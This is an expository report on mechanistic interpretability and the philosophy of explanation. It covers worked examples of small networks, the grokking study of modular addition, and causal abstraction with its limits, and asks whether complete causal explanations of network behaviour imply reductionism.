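# Complete causal explanations of neural network behaviour, and whether they imply reductionism

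## What is known about a neural network, and what remains to be explained

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple fixed functions. Programmers write the rules of the arithmetic, but an automatic process called training sets most of the numbers it uses. Neural networks now write prose, translate and produce working software, and the study of why a given network produced a given output has become its own research field. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of that field that explains behaviour by finding the internal parts and operations that cause it.

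Researchers disagree about how much remains to be explained, largely because they disagree about what a complete causal explanation would contain. A philosophical dispute also depends on the answer. If a complete explanation must list every cause, including every multiplication, then it may seem that a description of the numbers (or the physics beneath them) leaves nothing out, and that talk of algorithms or beliefs inside a network is at best a convenient shorthand. Philosophers call this kind of view reductionism.

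### Weights, activations and the next token

A neural network is built from units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, sums the products, adds a number called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total (Jurafsky and Martin 2024, *Speech and Language Processing*). The result is the unit's activation. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the inputs are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and the bias is 0.5. The products are 0.10, 0.18 and 0.09, and adding the bias gives 0.87. The fixed function here is the sigmoid, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and it turns 0.87 into about 0.70.

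Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, from input to output. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input. The low-level description of the network consists of the weights, the activations and the arithmetic that connects them.

A language model is a neural network that processes text. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (2026). Each token becomes a list of numbers, and the layers transform these lists step by step. The network then outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. For the text "The capital of Germany is", an example in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), a good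 model puts most of the probability on "Berlin". A further step picks one token, often by a random draw weighted by those probabilities (*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, 2025). The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again. Each run uses only the weights and the text so far, so a finite list of numbers determines the probabilities. The choice of token then depends only on those probabilities and the draw.

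Training sets the weights, so nobody chooses them one by one. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that developers start with random values and have the model predict the next word in a huge body of text. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the values to make the right word slightly more likely. The model goes through this process trillions of times.

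### Reading the numbers and changing them

Chris Olah, who coined the term mechanistic interpretability, argues in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that studying a neural network is much easier than studying a brain. Researchers can record every neuron in a network on as many inputs as they like, without noise or fatigue. They can read the strength of every connection, while neuroscientists still struggle to map which neurons are connected. They can also switch off any neuron or set it to any value. Different laboratories can study exactly the same network, whereas no two brains are identical.

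This comparison makes some networks seem easier to study than they are. Olah sets about 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex against about 1,000 in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and concludes that one can simply study every neuron. But language models can have trillions of parameters (the weights and biases), and nobody studies those one at a time. Researchers also need the weights, which companies keep private for many of the leading models. Still, a researcher who has the weights can measure everything in the network, which isn't possible with a brain.

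Being able to change a network's internal values matters even more than being able to read them. In an intervention, a researcher overrides an internal value and observes what changes downstream. A very small network from Jurafsky and Martin shows what this adds. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1 (the "exclusive or" function). Two hidden units sit between input and output. Each adds the two inputs, the second also adds a bias of −1, and both turn any negative result into zero. The output is the first hidden activation minus twice the second. With one input on, the hidden activations are 1 and 0, so the output is 1. With both on, they are 2 and 1, so the output is 2 − 2 = 0.

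Now suppose that someone adds a third hidden unit, an exact copy of the second, but gives its connection to the output a weight of zero. The two units are active on the same inputs, and when both inputs are on, both units are active and the output is 0. Recording activations therefore can't distinguish them, but forcing their values can. With both inputs on, setting the second unit to zero changes the output from 0 to 2, while setting the copy to zero leaves it at 0.

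Real networks raise the same problem. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as a word's grammatical role from the network's activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that a successful probe establishes only a correlation. It can fail to establish even that, since many poorly controlled probes appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024, *Mechanistic?*).

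This report often refers to interchange interventions, also called activation patching, in which a researcher runs the network on one input, saves some of the activations, and inserts them into a run on another input. For example, a researcher might save activations from the prompt "The capital of Italy is" and insert them into a run on "The capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the inserted activations carry something that distinguishes the two countries, at least for this pair of prompts.

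Interventions also have limits. Quanta Magazine reports cases in which researchers switched off one part of a model and other parts took over its function, so a part can matter even if removing it doesn't change the model's output. A positive result can also mislead. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) objects that many studies locate components with a causal effect and call that a mechanism, although a mechanism in the classic sense also includes what the parts do and how their organisation produces the behaviour.

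### Two opposite complaints

Some people think that this access leaves nothing to explain, because engineers wrote down the mathematics and anyone with the weights can carry it out. The premises, at least, are hardly in dispute. Gyges accepts all of them in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, agreeing that a network is a stack of matrices, that training is calculus and that a language model is literally "glorified autocomplete".

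Gyges nevertheless makes the opposite complaint, that almost nothing has been explained. The essay discusses a poem about bees that a language model wrote on request. Gyges knows that matrices produced the poem and that training produced the matrices, but not how these matrices led to this poem. Calling the model "just statistics" explains about as much as calling a river just water. Quanta Magazine makes the same point about the complete record of a model's parameters and activations. No neuroscientist has ever had such a full record of a brain, yet the numbers still "don't add up to an explanation", because nobody can use them to predict how the model will respond to a new prompt.

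"Almost nothing" is an impression that Gyges does not support with a measurement, and Gyges also gives exceptions. Researchers have evidence that some language models add two numbers by turning them into positions on a circle or helix and combining the rotations, although a model asked for its method produces a description of the carrying method taught in schools. This surprising explanation came from examining the models' internals, but it covers only one narrow skill.

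Even if the two camps agreed on every fact in the last three paragraphs, they would still disagree about whether the behaviour has an explanation, because they require different things of an explanation.

### What "complete" can mean

People who ask for a complete explanation may want any of four things. The original exclusive-or network is small enough to show each of them in full.

- **Enough to recompute the output.** Someone who has the explanation and the input can work out what the network will produce. A table with four rows does this for the small network, and the table mentions no internal part at all.
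- **Every cause listed.** This takes all nine weights and biases, both inputs and both hidden activations. On a strict reading of "every" it also takes the currents in the chip and the authors who picked the nine numbers.
- **Every relevant cause listed.** Here the list keeps only what made a difference to the thing in question. If the question is why the output dropped from 1 to 0 when the second input came on, the change in the second hidden unit belongs on the list. The authors do not.
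- **Enough for a person to understand and predict.** "Count the inputs that are on, and take away two if both are" would satisfy most people.

For a network with nine numbers, a single page can meet all four demands. For a large language model, an account can meet one demand and fail another. The file of weights, with the code that runs it, is enough to recompute the probabilities for any prompt, but a person would learn almost nothing from reading it. A list of every cause would be even longer, because it would also include the activations for each prompt. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that complete explanations of complicated causal systems would be "burdensome and counterproductive", and that explaining therefore means distilling. Distilling requires a rule for deciding which causes to leave out.

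Saphra and Wiegreffe use induction heads to illustrate how standards for a mechanistic explanation differ. Induction heads are components that help a language model continue a repeated sequence. Given "ABABA", they find an earlier "A" and pick up the token that followed it, which is "B". Many researchers count this as a mechanistic explanation of the prediction. A few research groups have proposed a stricter standard, not widely adopted, that requires the whole causal path from input to output. Under that standard, researchers would still have to explain how the network detects that the sequence repeats and how it gets from the earlier "B" to the final prediction.

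Understanding a network is also somewhat different from predicting its behaviour, though people often conflate the two. Sharkey and colleagues tie understanding to the ability to predict what a network will do, which makes understanding testable. But the four-row table predicts perfectly without showing how the network works. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the aim of the research as understanding mechanisms at several levels, beyond any pattern of inputs and outputs, and the table does not meet that aim.

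### The chip, the numbers and the algorithm

A neural network can be described at several levels, and "low-level" could refer to more than one of them. The lowest level is the chip, with its transistors and voltages. The next level up consists of the weights, activations and arithmetic, which is what "low-level description" means here. Higher-level descriptions include algorithms, which describe the computation in fewer and coarser steps, such as counting the inputs that are on and subtracting two. They also include accounts in terms of features (properties of the input that the network represents) or beliefs.

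Each level leaves much about the one below undetermined. The same weights can run on different makes of chip, with small rounding differences. The same algorithm can also run on different weights. Doubling every number that feeds the two hidden units of the small network, and halving the two weights that lead out of them, changes neither the outputs nor the method. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. Different algorithms can also produce the same behaviour. A network could instead compute "exclusive or" by subtracting each input from the other, turning negative results into zero and adding what remains. Its four-row table would be identical to the small network's, so one would have to look inside the networks to tell them apart.

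The weights are numbers, and many different physical arrangements can store the same ones. Anyone who says that the weights explain everything is therefore already explaining the network at a level above the physics.

### Three claims under one name

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) mentions that critics have called the field "reductionist". The word covers at least three claims, and a person can hold one without the others.

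The mildest reductionist claim is that everything depends on the physical. Two computers that are alike in every physical respect, including their inputs, cannot be running different algorithms. Philosophers call this dependence supervenience, and few people who work on neural networks would deny it. It does not settle which description of a network best explains its behaviour.

Explanatory reductionism makes the stronger claim that a lower-level explanation is always better than a higher-level one, or can always replace it. The small network gives some reason to doubt this. Its algorithm directly shows what the versions before and after the doubling and halving have in common, while the two lists of weights make this hard to see. A defender can reply that a patient reader could still work it out from the lists. Whether that is a good reply depends on which of the four kinds of completeness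 one wanted.

The boldest claim is that an algorithm or a belief is not a real cause in its own right, but is either identical to some physical cause or not a cause at all. Physical reductionism combines this claim with the view that the physical facts give the whole explanation. The best-known support for the causal claim is the exclusion principle, roughly the idea that an effect with a sufficient lower-level cause cannot also have a separate higher-level one. Someone can accept the causal claim and still reject explanatory reductionism, by holding that humans cannot do without talk of algorithms even though it is false as an account of what causes the behaviour.

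Williams and colleagues think researchers can safely dismiss the charge. They argue that mechanisms sit inside other mechanisms, as the opening and closing of ion channels sits inside the firing of a neuron, and that looking for mechanisms does not commit anyone to treating the lower ones as more important or more "real". This answers the second and third claims for a researcher who is content to work at whichever level suits the question. It is a weaker answer for someone who insists that an explanation is incomplete until it lists every cause, because that person has to say whether the algorithm belongs on the list beside the weights or can be left out once the weights are listed.

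## The view that the known arithmetic already explains everything

Anyone who has a neural network's weights and the prompt can recompute the output and check each step, so the arithmetic leaves nothing unexplained for someone who wants only to do that. None of the steps is a belief or an act of understanding. Cappelen and Dever's *Going Whole Hog* (2025) quotes the writer Cal Newport, who attributes ChatGPT's brilliance to "the relentless churning of endless multiplications" and thinks that people who know this can be less impressed.

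Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. The weights, the prompt, the arithmetic and the random draw together determine what the network writes.
2. A full statement of these contains no beliefs or goals, and no algorithm beyond the arithmetic itself.
3. If an account determines the output and anyone can check it, the output needs no further explanation.
4. Therefore nobody needs beliefs, goals or higher-level algorithms to explain what the network writes.

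Few people would dispute that the arithmetic determines the output. Chips round numbers slightly differently, but a record of the rounding would account for the differences. The further claim that the output needs no other explanation can be disputed. The voltages in a pocket calculator are enough to produce a 12 when someone types 7 + 5. The calculator also shows 12 because it adds, and that explanation applies equally to calculators with different wiring.

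A defender can grant this and still call the second explanation optional. The arithmetic reproduces every output exactly, which no higher-level account of a large language model has done. It also doesn't assume that anything further exists inside the machine. A good reply has to address both of these advantages.

### What the word "just" adds

Cappelen and Dever, two philosophers who argue that language models have minds, begin with a cruder version of this view. Its proponents, whom they call "Just an X" sceptics, describe the technology correctly (as autocomplete, say) and then conclude that it is nothing more. The conclusion doesn't follow. Michael Jordan is a basketball player and a van Gogh is pigment in oil, but neither is only that. Cappelen and Dever admit that the rhetoric is more persuasive when people are less sure what other features the thing has, as when a sceptic calls the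 human brain just a network of electric transmissions.

They then consider a sceptic who adds the missing premise, that the X features fully explain everything the system does. They reply that nobody has established this for text prediction, or knows how to. They also argue that if the things to be explained include understanding questions and answering them, the sceptic has already admitted that the model does both, and that leaving these out assumes the conclusion.

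A sceptic who relies on the arithmetic can answer each point. "Text prediction" is a loose description, and showing that it accounts for everything would take a great deal of work, but the arithmetic did produce every token. To answer the dilemma, the sceptic can choose to explain something both sides accept, the sequence of tokens on the screen, and ask what understanding would add to the explanation. This assumes nothing about whether the model understands, but it turns the dispute into a comparison of two explanations, where the word "just" adds nothing to the argument. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that they took their opening examples from journalists, bloggers and some scholars, and that more careful versions exist.

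"Just a next-token predictor" differs from "just matrix multiplication" because it usually refers to the goal of training. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) object to inferring that a system is simple because its goal is simple. They write that by the same reasoning humans would be "just next-child producers", since natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. They use the label "Justaism", which they credit to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, for dismissals that never specify which capacity the model lacks. They add that the description is often false, because developers now also train most models on human feedback and rule-based rewards. They also criticise "just a machine", the view that cognition belongs to humans by definition. They accept that this view is logically valid, but researchers who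 study animals learned a great deal by dropping the same restriction.

The analogy with evolution shows that a simple goal can produce a complicated mind, but not that next-token prediction has done so. Hussain and colleagues don't claim that it has. They allow that the environment in which humans evolved may have been richer than online text, and they offer no argument that language models think. They also exempt critics such as John Searle, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who distinguish the form of words from their meaning. A sceptic can therefore meet their demand by naming the capacity that language models lack. Defenders of the arithmetic can answer more easily that they never called the calculation simple.

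Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, make the stronger objection that reducing the models to token prediction loses important explanations of what they do. People who ask for a joke or for advice won't be satisfied with just any next token. The label "next token predictor" applies equally to a model that writes gibberish and one that is funny.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that the arithmetic makes talk of beliefs superfluous only if it is the better explanation and the two explanations compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other.

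The paper questions whether arithmetical and psychological explanations of a model's behaviour compete. People explain a human action by neurons and also by wishes, and it isn't obvious that one explanation rules out the other. A sceptic must either apply the argument to humans as well or say why the explanations compete only in machines. The paper concedes that the exclusion principle would give a reason to think they compete in humans too, although many philosophers would sooner accept that an action has two sufficient causes. It also concedes that developers train models on text full of reports of conscious experience, which plausibly explains why models produce such reports whether or not they experience anything.

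Grzankowski and colleagues also doubt that the arithmetic is the better explanation. Its greater economy would decide the matter only if the explanations were otherwise equal, and they find "it's matrix multiplication" uninformative because it fits any output and people apply it only afterwards. By contrast, the hypothesis that a model can track what others believe predicts new results. If the hypothesis is right, a model that passes a Sally-Anne test, in which it must work out where a character will look for an object that someone moved while she was away, will also pass other tests of this ability.

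This criticism applies to the slogan "it's matrix multiplication" but not to the weights themselves. Running the weights on the next hundred versions of the test shows exactly how the model responds, including where it fails and the belief-tracking hypothesis goes wrong, though this gives no way to predict the responses before the run. The paper's stronger point is that the slogan is equally true of a model that matches superficial patterns and a model with a general ability, so it isn't evidence that a model only matches patterns. One small network matched superficial patterns at one stage of its training and had a general ability at another.

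### A network that adds by rotating

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind current language models, to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding on a clock with hours numbered 0 to 112: 55 + 71 is 126, which wraps around to 13. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

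The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. The network gave the same answers to the training sums before and after the jump, and it was doing matrix multiplication both times.

The researchers could read every weight from the beginning, but finding out what the finished network did with them took a lot of manual work. It turned out to use this method:

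1. It treats each number as a rotation. The number *a* becomes an angle *wa*, where *w* is 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, called the frequency. The network represents the angle by its cosine and sine, which give the position of a point on a circle.
2. It combines the two rotations by multiplying and adding those values, since cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and a similar rule gives the sine. A total that passes the end of the dial wraps round by itself.
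3. It gives every candidate answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This amounts to rotating back by *c*. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when the point returns exactly to the start, which happens only for the right answer.
4. It does all this at five frequencies (*k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores, giving each frequency its own weighting.

Repeating the calculation at several frequencies matters because a single frequency barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. For 55 + 71, the correct answer, 13, scores 1 at frequency 14, but 21 scores 0.998. At frequency 35, 13 again scores 1, while 21 scores −0.990. Adding the two scores with equal weight gives 2 for 13 and almost 0 for 21.

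Some of the evidence comes from reading the weights. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six are sizeable in the weights that take in the numbers, and later parts of the network make significant use of just five. The rest comes from interventions. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's scores, the network did much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed everything except the five, the loss, a penalty for putting too little probability on the right answer, fell by 70%.

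### What the discovery added

The discovery did not help anyone predict the network's ordinary answers. A researcher can run the network on all 12,769 pairs, and the rule "add the numbers and take the remainder" predicts almost all the results without any examination of the network's internals.

The network has more than 200,000 weights, but its method can be described in four steps. The same steps also describe networks with quite different weights. The researchers trained four more from other random starting points, and all used rotation, though each had its own frequencies (2, 9, 19 and 31 in one case). However, *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up on related mathematical operations, calls this use of Fourier transforms (the mathematics of splitting a pattern into waves) elegant but specific to modular addition.

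The largest gain was in answering what-if questions. Someone who knows the method can say in advance that removing frequency 14 will ruin the network's performance and that removing frequency 15 won't. Knowing the method also let the researchers study what happened during training, an application that *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* singles out. They went back to partly trained versions of the network, removed the five frequencies, and measured how much worse each version did on the training sums. The damage grew steadily between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on unseen sums barely changed. So the rotation method was forming well before that accuracy jumped. The jump came while weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, was removing the memorised answers. The researchers chose which frequencies to remove by looking at the finished network, though they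 describe a variant that tries all 56. They also say they can't predict when such a jump will happen.

Someone who holds this view can reply that the arithmetic is also enough to answer every what-if question, because anyone can change the numbers and run the calculation again, which is how the researchers got their results. But somebody has to think of a change before they can calculate its effect. Removing frequency 14 alters a pattern spread across the scores for all 12,769 pairs, and hardly anyone would think of that change while looking at a list of weights.

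A network's method can be hard to recognise even when every weight is known. Researchers had all the weights of networks they had trained to do modular multiplication, on the same kind of dial, but the internal frequencies looked like a dense jumble, which suggested a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they had used a Fourier transform that suits addition. Every number except zero on a 113-hour dial is a power of 3 wrapped round the dial, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. With a transform that fits this structure, the same weights show a few clear frequencies, and the network turns out to reduce multiplication to addition.

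The defender still has the advantage on exactness, though. Nanda and colleagues write that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm, but 79 of the network's 512 hidden units fall short of their standard for a close match to a simple formula in one frequency, and the five-frequency formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores. Removing everything but the method also cuts the loss by 70%, so the discarded parts were affecting the network's output, and the method describes a slightly cleaner network than the one they trained. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) says that fully comprehending how transformers do modular addition remains challenging, especially in theory. The weights are still needed to get every probability to the last decimal place, but someone who wants to know why five networks with different weights all give the same answers will learn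 much more from the rotations.

### Whether the mechanism bears on understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, think that such discoveries also bear on whether a model understands anything. They start from the common philosophical view that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect. The rotation method connects all the sums through one principle, which a stored list of sums does not. They call this principled understanding and rank it above two simpler kinds. One is having a single internal feature that responds to something like the Golden Gate Bridge, both in pictures and in descriptions in many languages. The other is linking such features to represent facts, including facts that change as a situation develops.

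If they are right, understanding depends partly on how a model reaches its answers. In that case, "it's matrix multiplication" can't settle whether a model understands, because it was also true of the network that had memorised its sums. A sceptic can reject the starting definition and say that a network with no idea of what numbers are for has compressed some sums without understanding them. That seems a fair reply, but this sceptic has accepted that the network contains a general method and is now arguing about what understanding requires. Cappelen and Dever also object, though they think language models can understand. They deny that mechanistic interpretability can help anyone discover a language model's mental states, and start instead from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France.

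Beckmann and Queloz are cautious about large models, which they describe as a "motley mix" of mechanisms working in parallel. To add 36 and 59, one version of Claude combines an estimate of about 92 with separate mechanisms that determine the final digits to get 95. In studies of logical arguments, researchers found a circuit that follows the form of an argument correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override it. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument concluding that apples are institutions than one concluding that apples are fruits. Finding a principled mechanism in a large model therefore does not show that the mechanism produced a given answer. Researchers still have to trace that answer through the network.

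## The view that a complete explanation is a faithful higher-level algorithm

Because they knew the rotation method, Nanda and colleagues could work out which frequencies their network depended on. Such predictions suggest a general standard under which an algorithm with a few understandable steps completely explains a network's behaviour if it predicts what the network will do when researchers change the values that correspond to those steps. The algorithm doesn't have to mention every weight, but it can't omit or misplace a step that matters at its level of description.

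Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, developed much of the mathematics behind this standard. They want an account that people can understand and act on, which the network's arithmetic alone doesn't provide. It is often easy to invent a simple algorithm that does the same task as a network, so they ask when such an algorithm describes the network itself and when it is only a plausible story. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are confident that this question has an answer. They think that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a network is well defined.

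### Intervening and translating

In the mathematics, the network and the algorithm are both causal models. A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for each that computes its value from other variables. In the exclusive-or network, the variables are the two inputs, the two hidden activations and the output, and the rule for the output is the first hidden activation minus twice the second. An algorithm for the same task might have a variable for the number of inputs that are on.

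A hard intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules alone. Interchange interventions are hard interventions. Researchers call the input they are running the base, and the input that supplies the fixed values the source.

The alignment map links each variable in the algorithm to a group of variables in the network, with a rule for computing the algorithm variable's value from the values in the group. The groups can't overlap, and some network variables may belong to none of them. The map also translates an intervention on a whole group into an intervention on the matching algorithm variable.

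There are then two ways to find out what an intervention does, in the algorithm's terms:

1. Intervene on the network, run it, and translate the resulting values.
2. Translate the intervention, carry it out on the algorithm, and run that.

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention that the map covers, running the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. In symbols, τ(Run(*L* under *i*)) = Run(*H* under ω(*i*)), where *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm, *i* is an intervention on the network, τ translates values and ω translates interventions. Choosing an input counts as an intervention, so the algorithm must also match the network's ordinary behaviour.

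### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, which they do if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. Psychologists use versions of this task to test abstract thought. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

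If each object is a 0 or a 1, an obvious algorithm has three steps. The first sets B1 to 1 if the first pair matches and to 0 if it doesn't. The second sets B2 in the same way for the second pair. The third sets the answer, C, to 1 if B1 and B2 are equal and to 0 if they aren't. Each step is an XNOR gate, the opposite of exclusive or.

The network has four inputs, two layers of four hidden units, and one output. Every unit after the inputs turns negative results into zero, an operation called ReLU. The first hidden layer computes

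- H1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and H2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- H3 = ReLU(x3 − x4) and H4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

With inputs of 0 and 1, the sum H1 + H2 is 1 if the first pair differs and 0 if it matches. This sum is *p*, and the corresponding sum for the second pair is *q*. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(*p* − *q*), ReLU(*q* − *p*), *p* and *q*. The output unit multiplies these by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, adds the products, and applies ReLU. An output of zero means "same relation" (C = 1), and a positive output means "different relations" (C = 0).

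| First pair | Second pair | Sum before the last ReLU | Output | Translated answer | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches | matches | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| differs | matches | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| matches | differs | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| differs | differs | 0 − 1.98 = −1.98 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Many other algorithms would also reproduce the network's ordinary behaviour shown in the table, so testing this one requires intervening on its intermediate steps. The alignment map assigns H1 and H2 together to B1, which is 1 when the two activations are equal, and likewise assigns H3 and H4 to B2. It does not assign the second hidden layer to any variable.

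In one example, the base input is (0,0,0,0) and the source input is (1,0,0,0). On the base input, all the hidden activations and the output are 0, so the network answers "same". On the source input, H1 is 1 and H2 is 0. Inserting these two values into the base run makes the second layer 1, 0, 1 and 0, which raises the output from 0 to 0.01 and changes the answer to "different". In the algorithm, the same swap changes B1 from 1 to 0 while B2 stays at 1. B1 and B2 now differ, so C becomes 0, which matches the network's answer.

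A swap can also make the answer "same" by introducing a second mismatch. With (0,0,1,0) as the base, only the second pair differs, and the output is 0.01. Inserting H1 and H2 from the same source makes both pairs differ, and the output falls to 0, which agrees with the algorithm.

The rest of the network uses H1 and H2 only through their sum, and H3 and H4 only through theirs. Each sum is always 0 or 1, whatever the base and source, so the four rows of the table cover every possible swap.

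The algorithm omits much of the network's detail, including the size of the output and the second hidden layer. It also fails for some activations that no input produces. Suppose someone sets both H1 and H2 to 1 while the second pair matches. The two activations are equal, so the rule for B1 would count the first pair as matching, and the algorithm would return "same". But *p* is now 2, so the network's output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means "different". The map must therefore cover only activations that some input can produce. Someone with the weights can predict the excluded cases too, so the algorithm is complete over a narrower range of interventions than the low-level description.

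### Scoring an imperfect match

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, so researchers report how close they come. A common measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interchange interventions on which the network's translated output equals the algorithm's output. The pair-comparing network scores 100% with the map above. If the base and source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing, and the score is how often the network and the algorithm agree without intervention. Researchers who study circuits use related measures of how much of a network's behaviour a chosen part reproduces.

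A middling score can be hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher overlooks H2 and assumes that H1 alone records whether the first pair matches. With (0,0,0,0) as the base and (0,1,0,0) as the source, H1 is 0 in both runs, so swapping it changes nothing. The network still outputs "same", although the algorithm predicts "different". The 16 possible inputs give 256 combinations of base and source. Although the mistaken map misses half of the units that matter, it gives the right prediction for 176 of these combinations, or 69%.

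The score also depends on which interventions researchers try. *Causal Abstraction* lets the user choose these, along with how to measure the difference between two outputs and whether to report an average or something else. It suggests that for some safety purposes, people may need a perfectly faithful account for certain inputs and care less about the rest. This flexibility is sensible, but it means that "90% faithful" has no fixed meaning unless these choices are specified.

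### Variables spread across several units

Geiger and others also trained networks on the pair-comparing task instead of choosing the weights by hand, but they couldn't find groups of units that matched B1 and B2. Training tends to spread a piece of information over many units and to give each unit several purposes, so the values the algorithm needs may be present without belonging to any particular group.

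A small network in *Causal Abstraction* takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, rotates them by 20 degrees, and stores the result in two hidden units. The inputs (1,1) become about (1.28, 0.60), and (0,1) becomes about (0.34, 0.94), so changing the first input changes both units. If a researcher copies only the first unit from the (0,1) run into the (1,1) run, the result is (0.34, 0.60), which no input produces. But if the researcher rotates the activations from both runs back by 20 degrees, copies the first coordinate across, and rotates the result forward again, only the first input's value changes.

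An alignment map may redescribe a layer in new coordinates before dividing it into groups, as long as the change is reversible. A method called distributed alignment search uses training to look for a suitable rotation, trying many swaps and adjusting the rotation until the swaps' effects match the algorithm's predictions. For the trained pair-comparing networks, rotating a hidden layer was enough to find B1 and B2, though reading the weights had shown no sign of them.

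Reversible changes of coordinates can be much stranger than rotations. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit with the usual four inputs and two internal variables, D1 and D2. D1 is 1 if the first pair matches, but no variable records whether the second pair does. The circuit computes D2, the final answer, from all four inputs in a single step and copies it to the output. Nothing else in the circuit depends on D1, so changing it alone doesn't affect the output.

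Now let B1 be D1, and let B2 be 1 whenever D1 and D2 are equal. On every input, B2 is 1 exactly when the second pair matches. The change of coordinates is reversible, and the circuit satisfies the matching condition for the three-step algorithm. However, setting B1 to 0 now means setting D1 to 0 and giving D2 a new rule, under which it is 1 only if the second pair differs, so the researcher has to supply a comparison that the original circuit never made as a separate step. It's hard to believe that the original circuit was following the three-step algorithm.

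The choice of map also affects what one can claim about representation. Geiger, Harding and Icard use three conditions for when an internal state represents something: it carries information about the thing, the system uses that information in the task, and the state can be wrong. In the algorithm, B2 satisfies all three. If the second pair matches but someone forces B2 to 0, B2 misrepresents the pair and the answer is wrong. They argue that the odd circuit also satisfies the conditions, though indirectly. A permissive standard for algorithms therefore makes it easy to find representations too.

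### A proof that unrestricted maps allow too much

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a version of this problem before anyone applied it to neural networks. They argued that if any matching of physical states to computational states is acceptable, almost anything implements almost any computation. Many philosophers replied that a real implementation must also have the right causes and effects, which is what causal abstraction requires. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this requirement isn't enough if the alignment map can be any reversible function of each layer.

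According to their theorem, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that does the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even if the list is endless, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no information about the input disappears along the way.
- At every layer, for each possible output, some setting of the activations leads to it.
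- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a place, in the right order, with room to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

The authors think that the assumptions are reasonable for modern language models, though they know of settings in which the second or third fails. The last assumption restricts "any algorithm" to algorithms that give the same answers as the network. The theorem applies to all of these, however differently they reach the answers, but it doesn't show that a network that adds numbers implements a chess program.

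In outline, the proof builds the map one layer at a time. Different inputs always produce different activations, so the activations identify the input. The map can therefore compute the value that the algorithm's variable would have for that input and store it in a separate coordinate. The spare coordinates hold the rest of the information. When a researcher replaces the value, the map must convert the altered coordinates back into activations. Some activations produce the output that the algorithm requires after the replacement, so the map is defined to return those.

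Here the network only has to keep its inputs distinguishable and be able to produce each output, while the map carries out the algorithm. Similarly, someone could decode a shopping list as a sonnet by using a long codebook that already contains the sonnet.

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that researchers can find one in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained small networks on the pair-comparing task, with each object now a list of four numbers, and searched for maps. They compared three kinds of map, which used groups of individual units, rotations, or a reversible neural network. With rotations, the match with the three-step algorithm became much worse in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the trained network no longer represented B1 and B2 there in a simple form. With the reversible network as the map, the match was almost perfect in every layer.

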